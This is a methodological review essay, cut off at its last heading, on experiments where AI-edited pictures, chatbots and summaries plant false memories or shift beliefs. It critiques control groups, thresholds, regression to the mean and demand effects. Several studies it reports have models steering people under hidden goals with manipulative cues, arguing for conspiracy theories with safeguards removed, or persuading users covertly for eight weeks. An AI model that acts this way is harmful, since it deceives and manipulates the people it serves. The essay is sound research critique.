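In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people had two minutes to look through 24 pictures, including wedding photographs, holiday views and news scenes. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, they saw the set again in one of four forms. The control group saw the same pictures. A second group saw a set in which the researchers had changed 12 pictures with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools, for instance by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression. A third group saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original pictures, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited pictures.

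Participants then answered questions about the original pictures with "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". Each question came with a copy of the picture with a mask over the important detail. Any wrong answer counted as a false memory. The questions covered things the editing had added and things it had removed, so a general tendency to agree would not inflate the score, although it could in the witness interviews.

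| What people saw the second time | False answers out of 12 | Correct answers | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.27 (18.9%) | 7.94 | 1.80 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.84 (23.7%) | 6.98 | 2.18 |
| Edited pictures | 3.77 (31.4%) | 6.47 | 1.76 |
| Videos made from edited pictures | 4.64 (38.7%) | 5.26 | 2.10 |

In the headline result from Pataranutaporn and colleagues, videos of edited pictures produced 2.05 times as many false memories as the control condition, or an extra 2.4 wrong answers out of 12. Most of these came from the editing, which added 1.5 wrong answers when people saw pictures and 1.8 when they saw videos. Turning a picture into a video added 0.6 to 0.9. The evidence that video adds to the effect is mixed. Videos of edited pictures led to significantly fewer correct answers than the edited pictures themselves, but the paper lists no significant difference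 in wrong answers.

The control group saw the true pictures twice, the second time shortly before the test, so its members had a chance to pick up details they had missed. The people who read an accurate summary of the accident had a similar chance. No group saw the pictures only once, so the increase of 12.5 points from edited pictures includes any gain the control group made from a second look.

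Participants also had little reason to study the originals, because the researchers had told them they would see pictures and then "filtered" versions, and would give feedback on the filter. They spent about five seconds on each original. Someone who never noticed whether a crowd contained soldiers could only answer from the later picture, and its label, "AI-enhanced image", suggests better colours more than an added military vehicle. Some of these people should have chosen "unsure", but the share of "unsure" answers hardly differed between groups. Wrong answers replaced correct ones almost one for one, which would happen whether people relied on the newer picture or it altered their memory of the older one.

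### What the experiments have in common

Expressing each result as a share of wrong answers makes it easier to see how much depends on the comparison group. (The MIT group's 2025 chatbot experiment is missing because it measured recall in a different way.)

| Misleading material | Comparison group | Wrong answers: misled | Wrong answers: comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chatbot, tested at once | No questions about the video | 36.4% | 10.8% | 25.6 points |
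| GPT-4 chatbot, tested at once | Survey with the same misleading questions | 36.4% | 21.6% | 14.8 points |
| Edited summary | Accurate summary | 55.2% | 16.4% | 38.8 points |
| Edited pictures | Original pictures again | 31.4% | 18.9% | 12.5 points |
| Videos of edited pictures | Original pictures again | 38.7% | 18.9% | 19.8 points |

The experiments don't show that summaries are more dangerous than chatbots, even though the summary's effect looks the largest. The summary experiment asked about one sign that many people may have missed, offered no "unsure" option and compared the summary with a text that gave away the right answer. Under the no-impairment model, a neutral comparison would halve the effect, from 38.8 points to 19.4.

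The experiments show that a specific false detail in AI-generated material leads more people to give wrong answers about what they originally saw or read. Participants were randomly assigned, so the effect is causal, and it holds for text, conversation and pictures. That may be reason enough for a court or police force to keep such material away from witnesses until they have given their own account. Participants in the tests of the robbery, the accident and the pictures were not asked where they had come across the false detail, so those tests cannot show how often anyone came to remember seeing it.

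The studies also disagree on who is most at risk. Chan and colleagues tested 16 characteristics and found more false memories among people who were more familiar with AI, had less experience with chatbots or were more interested in crime. Sim, Eiger and Kohno found no significant link with chatbot use or trust in AI. Age was the only characteristic that mattered in the picture experiment, where its effect was slight, and it had no significant effect in the witness interviews. Familiarity with AI and experience with chatbots probably overlap a great deal, so their opposite effects may appear only because they were analysed together.

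### Comparisons with human sources

The MIT Media Lab concludes from its three experiments that AI systems have "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". Showing that this capacity is unprecedented would require comparing AI with earlier influences on memory, but none of the experiments included a human who supplied the same false details.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Хусаинов reports that among misled readers, 46.3% of those told it was an AI and 43.4% of those told it was a transcriber named the right sign. Neuroscience News took this to mean that knowing an AI wrote the text offered "zero cognitive defense". If the groups were of equal size, each had about 80 people, and the data are compatible with anything from the AI label lowering accuracy by 12 percentage points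 to raising it by 18. The result is no evidence that people trust an AI's errors more than a person's, but it cannot rule out a moderate difference in either direction. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, so the experiment compared labels, not AI writing with human writing. Any effect of a label may also fade, since *The AI Memory Gap* found that people often misremember which texts they wrote with an AI.

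Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test. The robot influenced them about as much as a human did, and 77% of the false words turned up as errors in participants' memories. The 77% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of those words people would have produced unprompted, but the comparison with a human does not depend on that share.

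Memory researchers outside the MIT group have also found an effect. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, including Kimberley Wade, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. According to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, errors in the report distorted both participants' memory and their perception of the incident. Two safeguards, one of which had people actively review the report, gave partial protection. Participants knew the incident only from a text, so they had to decide which of two documents to believe. That made them more like an officer checking a colleague's report than an eyewitness.

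## Belief ratings before and after a conversation with an AI

In the memory experiments, the researchers knew whether the robbers had arrived by car, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. Most experiments on AI persuasion ask for opinions, such as whether the police should use facial recognition. Researchers can't mark an opinion right or wrong, so they measure how much it changes.

In the usual design, participants rate a statement or choice from 0 to 100. They then talk to a chatbot that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement or choice again. A control group gives the same two ratings but does something else in between. The effect is the difference between the average changes in the two groups.

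### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues used this design in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The AI was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

In the policy studies, participants gave their opinion on a proposal under debate in their country. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger but riskier than the other. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements.

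After the first rating, participants did one of three things, which the researchers chose at random:

- In the "explicit steering" group, they talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- In the "non-explicit steering" group, the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those cues. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
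- In the control group, participants turned over six cards that also favoured one side. In finance, for example, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their second rating and completed two tasks that tested whether they would act on it.

Akbulut and colleagues turned each pair of ratings into a yes or no instead of reporting the average change in points. A participant who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards "flipped" if their second rating crossed the midpoint of 50. A participant who began on the same side, or at exactly 50, had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 and read arguments for a higher rating had to reach 80 to count as strengthened.

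### Crossing a threshold by chance

A rule like this can treat a small change as a success and a large one as a failure. A participant who moves from 49 to 51 has flipped, but one who moves from 95 to 55 has not. Someone who starts at 60 has to move 20 points for their belief to count as strengthened, while someone who starts at 96 has to move only two.

Ratings also vary when nobody has tried to influence them. Suppose a man's settled view of a policy is 45, but each time he moves the slider he misses that value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. He gives a rating above 50 whenever the error is more than half a standard deviation upwards:

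P(rating > 50) = P(Z > (50 − 45)/10) = P(Z > 0.5) ≈ 0.31

Out of 100 people like him who first gave a rating below 50, about 31 would therefore give a second rating above 50 and seem to have changed their minds, although nobody had said anything to them. People with a settled view of 20 would give a rating above 50 only about once in 740 ratings.

The threshold also makes the measured effect depend on where people start. If a conversation raises everyone's settled view by five points, the share rating above 50 rises from 31% to 50% among people who started at 45, but only from 0.1% to 0.6% among people who started at 20. An AI could therefore produce many more flips on a subject where most people are undecided than on one where they hold firm views, even if it moved everyone by the same amount.

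### Regression to the mean

Random error also causes a problem when researchers group people by their first rating. Many people who give an unusually high rating do so partly because their error was positive that time, so their next rating tends to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose settled views average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and the error again has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the ratings is 20² + 10² = 500, of which 400, or 80%, comes from real differences of opinion. People who first give a rating of 70 will then give an average second rating of:

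50 + 0.8 × (70 − 50) = 66

An AI that argued against them in between would appear to have moved them four points without having had any effect.

Counting people who switch sides can mislead even more. The man with the settled view of 45 gives a first rating above 50 about 31% of the time, and the researchers then class him as a supporter of the policy. His second rating falls below 50 about 69% of the time. A chatbot that argued against the policy would therefore seem to persuade about 69% of such supporters, even though they had slightly opposed it all along.

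The bias is most serious when the AI always argues against a participant's first answer, because regression and persuasion then shift the second answer in the same direction. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies in which the AI argued against every first answer below 40 or above 60. It therefore calls the overall changes "not clean causal estimates of persuasion". Its main result compares people who had received a warning about AI persuasion with people who had not, and regression affects both groups equally.

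A control group solves the problem in the same way. In the Google DeepMind studies, the researchers randomly chose which side the model or the cards would promote and applied the same rules to everyone. Random errors therefore add flips to all three groups, and the difference between the groups is still a causal effect.

### Compared with slanted cards

The published counts give these percentages:

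| Outcome | Subject | Slanted cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Strengthened | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed significantly more beliefs than the cards did. In health, the version instructed to manipulate flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but the other version strengthened significantly fewer beliefs than the cards.

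Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can look larger than the differences in the table. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. The odds for the cards were 153/282, or 0.54, which makes the odds ratio 3.44. The share of people who flipped was 1.85 times as high with the AI as with the cards (65% versus 35%), not 3.44 times.

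Because the cards were slanted too, the difference of 30 percentage points in finance does not measure the AI's effect compared with no influence at all. If 20% of the participants would have crossed the midpoint just by rating the funds twice, the cards added 15 points and the AI added 45. If 35% would have done so, the cards added nothing and the AI added 30. To find out, researchers would need a fourth group that gave both ratings without seeing any arguments. The 31% in policy happens to match the figure for the man with the settled view of 45, so a flip rate of this size can occur without any persuasion.

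The slanted control also makes it hard to rank the three subjects. The health result looks weak partly because the health cards were unusually effective. These cards were reviews from a focus group, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have found them more appealing than the analysts' views or search results on the other cards. Participants also rated the AI as less knowledgeable on health. Under non-explicit steering, it scored 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy. The low health figures could reflect effective cards, a chatbot that seemed less knowledgeable, or people who are harder to persuade about supplements.

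Slanted text is a sensible comparison for a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are more dangerous than the leaflets and advertisements people already read. But the conversation also differed from the cards in length, number of arguments and whether the arguments responded to the participant. As with the MIT group's misleading chatbot, only a comparison with a text of equal length and content would isolate the effect of the exchange itself.

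Other researchers give the control group a conversation too. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, some participants talked to the AI about something other than politics, while the rest talked to an AI that tried to strengthen or weaken their political views. The political conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it. The strengthened beliefs in the Google DeepMind policy studies don't contradict this, because people can move towards the end of a scale without becoming more confident, and those studies compared AI conversations with cards.

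### Petitions, investments and supplements

After the second rating, participants in the policy studies could sign an anonymous petition and donate part of their bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. Those in the finance studies could ask to discuss their strategy with a professional adviser and invest a small extra bonus in it. In the health studies, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred. The campaign groups and the funds were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end, so they believed real money was at stake when they made their choices.

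| Action | Slanted cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to the campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Asked for a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked for a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Only the differences for petitions and investments were statistically significant. The AI affected people's ratings much more than their actions. In policy, explicit steering raised the share who flipped by about 18 percentage points but the share who donated by less than three.

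Even the significant results need careful interpretation, because the tasks were based on each participant's final opinion, whatever the AI had recommended. In finance, the outcome was whether people invested the bonus in the strategy they had settled on. Those who invested counted the same whether they had followed the AI's advice or rejected it. The rise from 52% to 62% therefore shows that the conversation made people more willing to invest, but not that the AI steered them into the fund it was promoting. They may have felt more confident after discussing the funds at length.

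Investing was also a reasonable decision. In the British version, the extra £1 could double, stay the same or fall to 50p. If these outcomes were equally likely, it would become £1.17 on average. A harmful effect would be easier to recognise if the AI promoted an option that was clearly worse for the participant and researchers counted how many people paid for it.

### Differences between countries

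Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, for example, they took both kinds of action more often, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another.

That is good advice, but these comparisons don't test it directly. The researchers pooled the groups within each country and compared how often people changed their minds or acted, without subtracting the rate among those who read the cards. If Indians donate more often than Britons after reading cards, and more often by the same margin after talking to an AI, the pooled rates will differ even though the AI has the same effect in both countries. A direct test would compare the gap between the AI and the cards in India with the same gap in Britain.

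### Manipulative cues and success

Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet similar shares of participants flipped, 49% and 46% respectively, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

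This comparison is fairly strong evidence because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. It suggests that developers cannot judge how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative cues. In a few cases, though, Akbulut and colleagues found that the instruction to manipulate made a difference. It significantly increased the two belief outcomes in health, and belief strengthening in finance. But they measured the cues only in policy, so we don't know whether extra cues explain those results.

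They also checked which cues were associated with belief change in individual conversations. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so if it had maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the media. None of the cues was significantly associated with behaviour. This evidence is weaker because the cues were not randomly assigned to conversations. The model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped.

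The AI judge's errors could also hide a real link. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. When experts reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their agreement with laypeople was slightly below 0. If neither people nor machines can reliably tell whether a remark is manipulative, the number of such remarks will be a poor predictor.

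### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who gave ratings between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each of them to a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued either for the theory or against it.

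| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

The gap between the two groups in each experiment is a sound causal estimate. With the safeguards removed, people who heard arguments for the theory ended up about 26 points further towards belief than people who heard arguments against it. Each side's share of the gap is less certain, because no group rated a theory twice without hearing any arguments. If describing a theory and rating it twice lowers belief by two points on its own, the first row should read +15.7 and −10.1.

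This matters for the headline claims, which compare the two sides. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI was as good at spreading conspiracy beliefs as at reducing them, and that truth gained an advantage only when they told the model to be accurate. Part of this advantage came from refusals. Under that instruction, the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. This implies that belief rose by about eight points in the conversations where it did argue for the theory. The paper reports a 67% drop in effectiveness compared with the standard model, but 67% is roughly the share that remained (8 out of 11.9). Among comparable conversations, arguments against the theory still had an advantage of 3.2 points, but a natural drift of 1.6 points towards disbelief would be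 enough to explain it.

The choice of outcome measure could also have changed which side appeared more persuasive. With the safeguards removed, the average changes were about equal. But 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Changes of 10 to 20 points were more common among those who heard arguments in favour. A researcher who counted everyone who moved at least 10 points would therefore have found falsehood more persuasive than truth, while a 40-point threshold would have given the opposite result.

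After the conversation, the people who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them, and then talked to another AI that corrected the first one's false claims. Their belief fell below its starting level, by 5.8 points in the first experiment. The correction evidently lowered their ratings, but they had also just read that the study was about AI persuasion and could tell which answer would now look sensible.

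### Search summaries and eight weeks of ordinary use

Two other experiments included a group that received no persuasion from the AI. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, with either no AI summary or one that emphasised benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable, and those who read about harms had attitudes 0.27 standard deviations less favourable. Comparing the two summaries would have roughly doubled the effect, just as comparing a misleading summary of the car accident with an accurate one did.

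Xu and colleagues also report that the summaries affected people's intentions and their support for policies. Their overall tests support this, but most of the evidence comes from the summaries about harms, which lowered intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and policy support by 0.23. The summaries about benefits raised them by only 0.09 and 0.04, and neither increase was significant on its own. The difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that describing harms persuades people more than describing benefits.

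All these experiments showed people the persuasive material directly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested an AI that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then each had one openly persuasive conversation.

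The eight covert weeks shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The comparison again depends on the scale, since the open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the covert weeks on the attitude scale and 21 times on the yes-or-no question. If attitudes follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves at most about 14% of people across any single cut-off, which is less than the 21 points on the yes-or-no question. Answers to that question were therefore probably easier to change than attitudes on the scale as a whole.

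Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into a political argument. The evidence is good for this kind of covert influence, since the comparison with an unmodified chatbot removes both regression to the mean and any effect of using a chatbot for two months. But the 1-point effect is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who rarely mentioned the policy. If only one in ten had discussed it, and nobody else had changed, the effect on those who did would be 10 points. The average is the right figure for estimating such a chatbot's effect on an electorate, but the effect on people who discuss the policy would matter more for a topic that users raise every day.

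### Whether the new belief is true

An AI can shift a rating by misleading people or by telling them something new and true, and most of these outcomes don't show which happened. Policy questions and the choice between two invented funds have no correct answer, so a participant who changes their answer after hearing a sound argument about facial recognition counts the same as one who does so after a false promise. The search summaries have the same limitation, because a treatment can have both benefits and harms, and a summary of only one may be accurate but incomplete.

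In the conspiracy experiments, a rise in belief is usually a move away from the truth, because most popular conspiracy theories have little evidence behind them. But participants chose their own theories, and some of these could be partly right. Costello and colleagues also had an AI system rate the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100. The standard model's claims for the theories averaged 77, and its claims against them averaged 89.

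To tell whether someone has been honestly informed, researchers need to judge the belief the person ends up with as well as check each claim. A model can mislead people with true statements by selecting suspicious facts and leaving out the context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

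They can do so by asking questions with known answers. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. In each session, participants first judged some items, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, then judged new items on their own. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the AI's help. On new items without help, it was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

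Here the outcome does separate learning the truth from being misled, and accepting a correction from acquiring a skill. The people who accepted the AI's corrections did not become better at spotting fakes. It is less clear whether the AI made them worse. Their performance declined over time, but they may have grown bored or met harder items. A comparison group that took the same tests without a chatbot would help to rule out these explanations. Each unassisted test also used only four new items, so a single answer changed a person's score by 25 percentage points.

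The 21% gain depended on an accurate chatbot. Rani and colleagues had tested the chatbot on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six that it got wrong. If they had kept those six, the chatbot would have argued for the wrong answer on 11% of the items, and participants who trusted it would have become less accurate on them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested that situation deliberately. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that was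 always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

The questions were deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test with two options per question, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so the wrong answers must often have seemed plausible. On easier questions, people might have recognised more of the false arguments. Even so, researchers should report persuasion towards true and false answers separately. In this experiment, a single figure for "persuaded by the AI" would have combined people it corrected with people it misled.

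| Study | What the AI is compared with | Does the outcome separate being misled from being persuaded by true information? |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted cards | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Search results without a summary | No |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | An unmodified chatbot | No |
| Costello and colleagues | An AI that argues the opposite side | Partly, because most of the theories are probably false |
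| Rani and colleagues | The same people at an earlier time | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | AIs with different rates of correct advice | Yes |

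## Experiments that test whether participants give the answer they think is wanted

People who report a changed belief after talking to a chatbot, or tell an interviewer that they are starting to remember a childhood event, may only be trying to help the researchers. Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that most volunteers want to be "good subjects" whose answers support the hypothesis. In one of his informal trials, volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. They were still working when he gave up after five and a half hours. Other volunteers kept going for hours even though they had to tear up every sheet they finished.

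Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the hypothesis, including campus rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. If people take the same test twice with something in between, he wrote, "even the dullest college student" realises that the researchers expect a change.

A cue affects the results only if participants notice it, work out what the researchers want, and are both willing and able to supply it. Each step is possible in a planted-memory interview and in an AI study that asks the same question before and after a conversation:

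| Step | Planted-memory interview | AI conversation between two identical ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a cue | The interviewer treats the event as real and asks for more detail | The same slider appears again after a one-sided conversation |
| Infer what is wanted | "I should try to remember this" | "They want to see whether I moved" |
| Be willing | The interviewer is friendly and has given up an afternoon | The researchers approve the payment |
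| Be able | The participant has to produce details of the event | The participant only has to move the slider |

In a false memory interview, participants can comply without guessing the true hypothesis. They think the event happened, so remembering it seems helpful. But complying requires them to invent details, so it may produce hesitant fragments, which coders class as partial memories, more often than full accounts. Complying is easier in a chatbot study, because moving a slider takes little effort and the chatbot's arguments make the expected direction obvious.

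Cues about the expected result can be enough to produce it. Orne and a colleague left people in a quiet, well-lit room for four hours. Some had signed an alarming release form and could press a red "panic button". Ten others had no button and were told they were the control group for a study of sensory deprivation. Neither group underwent sensory deprivation, but they differed on 13 of 14 measures in the direction that sensory deprivation research would predict. The groups were small and only six of the differences passed a lenient test of significance, although the overall pattern was unlikely to be due to chance.

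### Telling participants the hypothesis

The direct way to measure demand is to tell a random selection of participants what the researchers expect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, which reports five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated well-known political science experiments, including one on whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party. Some participants received no information about the purpose, some received a hint, and some read the hypothesis in full.

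The outcome was the change in the experiment's effect:

(treated − control, with the hypothesis revealed) − (treated − control, without it)

The average change was indistinguishable from zero. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and about five in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company, whose participants seemed to pay less attention. In every sample, many people could not pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it.

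Economists found that a simpler hint changed answers only slightly. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019), about 19,000 people did one of 11 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest. One "weak" hint told people that the researchers expected those who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and the opposite hint said less. Answers under the two hints differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When "strong" hints said "You will do us a favor" by choosing more, or less, the average difference rose to 0.6 standard deviations.

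Coles and colleagues' *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies. Telling people the hypothesis moved their answers towards it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. If the underlying effects are normally distributed with the reported spread, revealing the hypothesis would move answers away from it in about a quarter of settings. Orne had suggested that this happens because people overcorrect in trying to be honest when the researchers' wishes are too obvious.

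### Why the results differ

The three figures measure different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether a hint changes the gap between two groups, so a hint that moved both groups equally would count as having no effect. Their participants typically read that people respond differently to two versions of something, saw only one version, and then had the difficult task of working out which answer would help. The economists simply told people either to give more or to give less. Their 0.13 is also the difference between answers under two opposite hints, so one hint alone should move answers by about half that if both are equally effective.

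The setting also matters. According to *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), the meta-analysis consists mostly of in-person studies of students, and the effects were smaller online. A hint can be much more forceful in person than on a screen, where people can easily skim over a sentence. In *The Good-Subject Effect* (Nichols and Maner, 2008), for example, a confederate of the researchers told participants the supposed hypothesis before they began.

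Woodley and colleagues ran three online experiments with 2,252 people. One repeated the money-sharing task with the weak hints. Among people told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% identified that as the hypothesis, compared with 7% of those told that the researchers expected the opposite. The first group gave an average of 35 cents out of a dollar, the second gave 31, and people without a hint gave 32. Neither group differed significantly from the people without a hint. But the gap between the two groups was 0.17 standard deviations and just missed significance (p = 0.058), so the result is compatible with the small response the economists found.

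The third experiment is the closest to an AI persuasion study. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics, watched flashing images and gave the rating again. The researchers told one group that the images were designed to increase warmth, another that they were designed to reduce it and a third that they were designed to leave it unchanged. Each image lasted 16 milliseconds and was unlikely to have any effect, so a change that matched the stated purpose would have come from participants giving the answer they thought was wanted. The average changes were +0.04, −0.19 and +0.14 points, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals rule out a difference of much more than one point between either of the first two groups and the group told to expect no change.

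This is reassuring for AI studies that find changes of 12 to 14 points, but it isn't conclusive. The images took about 24 seconds, so people could easily remember their first rating, and most of them did not think such images would affect anyone. After a long conversation full of arguments, people have a respectable reason to change their rating. In a 2021 paper, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston also offered reassurance about asking the same question twice, and recommended the design wherever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

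The size of the claimed effect also matters. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports an attempt to distort results by giving strong, opposite hints to the two groups being compared. The hints never removed or reversed a real effect, but in large online samples they could create a small one where none existed. The open political conversation in the previous section shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, which is more than the average gap between groups given opposite weak hints but less than the gap between groups given opposite strong ones. Demand is a more serious rival explanation for an effect of 0.05 standard deviations than for one of that size.

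### Putting a range on the effect

Demand biases a comparison only if it affects the groups differently:

observed difference = true effect + demand in the AI group − demand in the control group

In the Google DeepMind studies, the control participants also read one-sided material between two ratings, so some of the demand effect should cancel out when the groups are compared. Less of it cancels out if the control task is obviously unrelated to the question. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the treatment itself gives participants cues about which answer is wanted.

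Researchers can't observe either demand term, but de Quidt and colleagues showed how to put limits on them by adding hints deliberately. Suppose people rate a policy before and after talking to an AI that argues for it, while a control group talks to the AI about cooking. The researchers tell some people in each group that they expect ratings to rise, and others that they expect them to stay the same. The average changes, in points, are:

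| Hint | AI argues for the policy | AI talks about cooking |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9 | +2 |
| "We expect ratings to rise" | +11 | +3 |
| "We expect ratings to stay the same" | +7 | +1 |

The ordinary result is 9 − 2 = 7 points. For the lower limit, the researchers take the AI group that expected no change and the control group that expected a rise:

7 − 3 = 4 points

For the upper limit, they do the reverse:

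11 − 1 = 10 points

So the effect without demand is between 4 and 10 points, before allowing for sampling error. Because this range excludes zero, demand of this strength cannot explain the whole result. Comparing groups that received the same hint narrows the range to 6 to 8 points, but this requires the stronger assumption that both groups then have the same idea of what the researchers want and are equally willing to act on it.

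de Quidt and colleagues applied the method to a task in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Paying them one cent per 100 points increased their effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak hints, and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones. Pay clearly increased effort in either case, but the strong hints leave its size very uncertain.

The range is valid only if the hints are at least as strong as the cues already in the study. If participants in the example were still trying to please the researchers after reading that no change was expected, +7 is too high and the true lower limit is below 4. The method also assumes that few people do the opposite of what they are told. In a test with strong hints, about 65% of participants moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% did the opposite.

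Hints are harder to use in memory experiments, because they can change what the experiment tests. If researchers say they expect readers of a summary to misremember a road sign, they also reveal that the summary is wrong. A vaguer hint, such as "We expect most people to answer yes to these questions", would avoid this. It would suit the police-chatbot experiment, where "yes" was the false answer to every critical question.

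De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review such work in economics and conclude that good design is normally enough, with bounds on demand effects as a further check if doubts remain. That seems a reasonable starting point for online studies of AI, but a less reasonable one for repeated interviews in which an interviewer presses people to remember.

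### Cover stories and asking what people guessed

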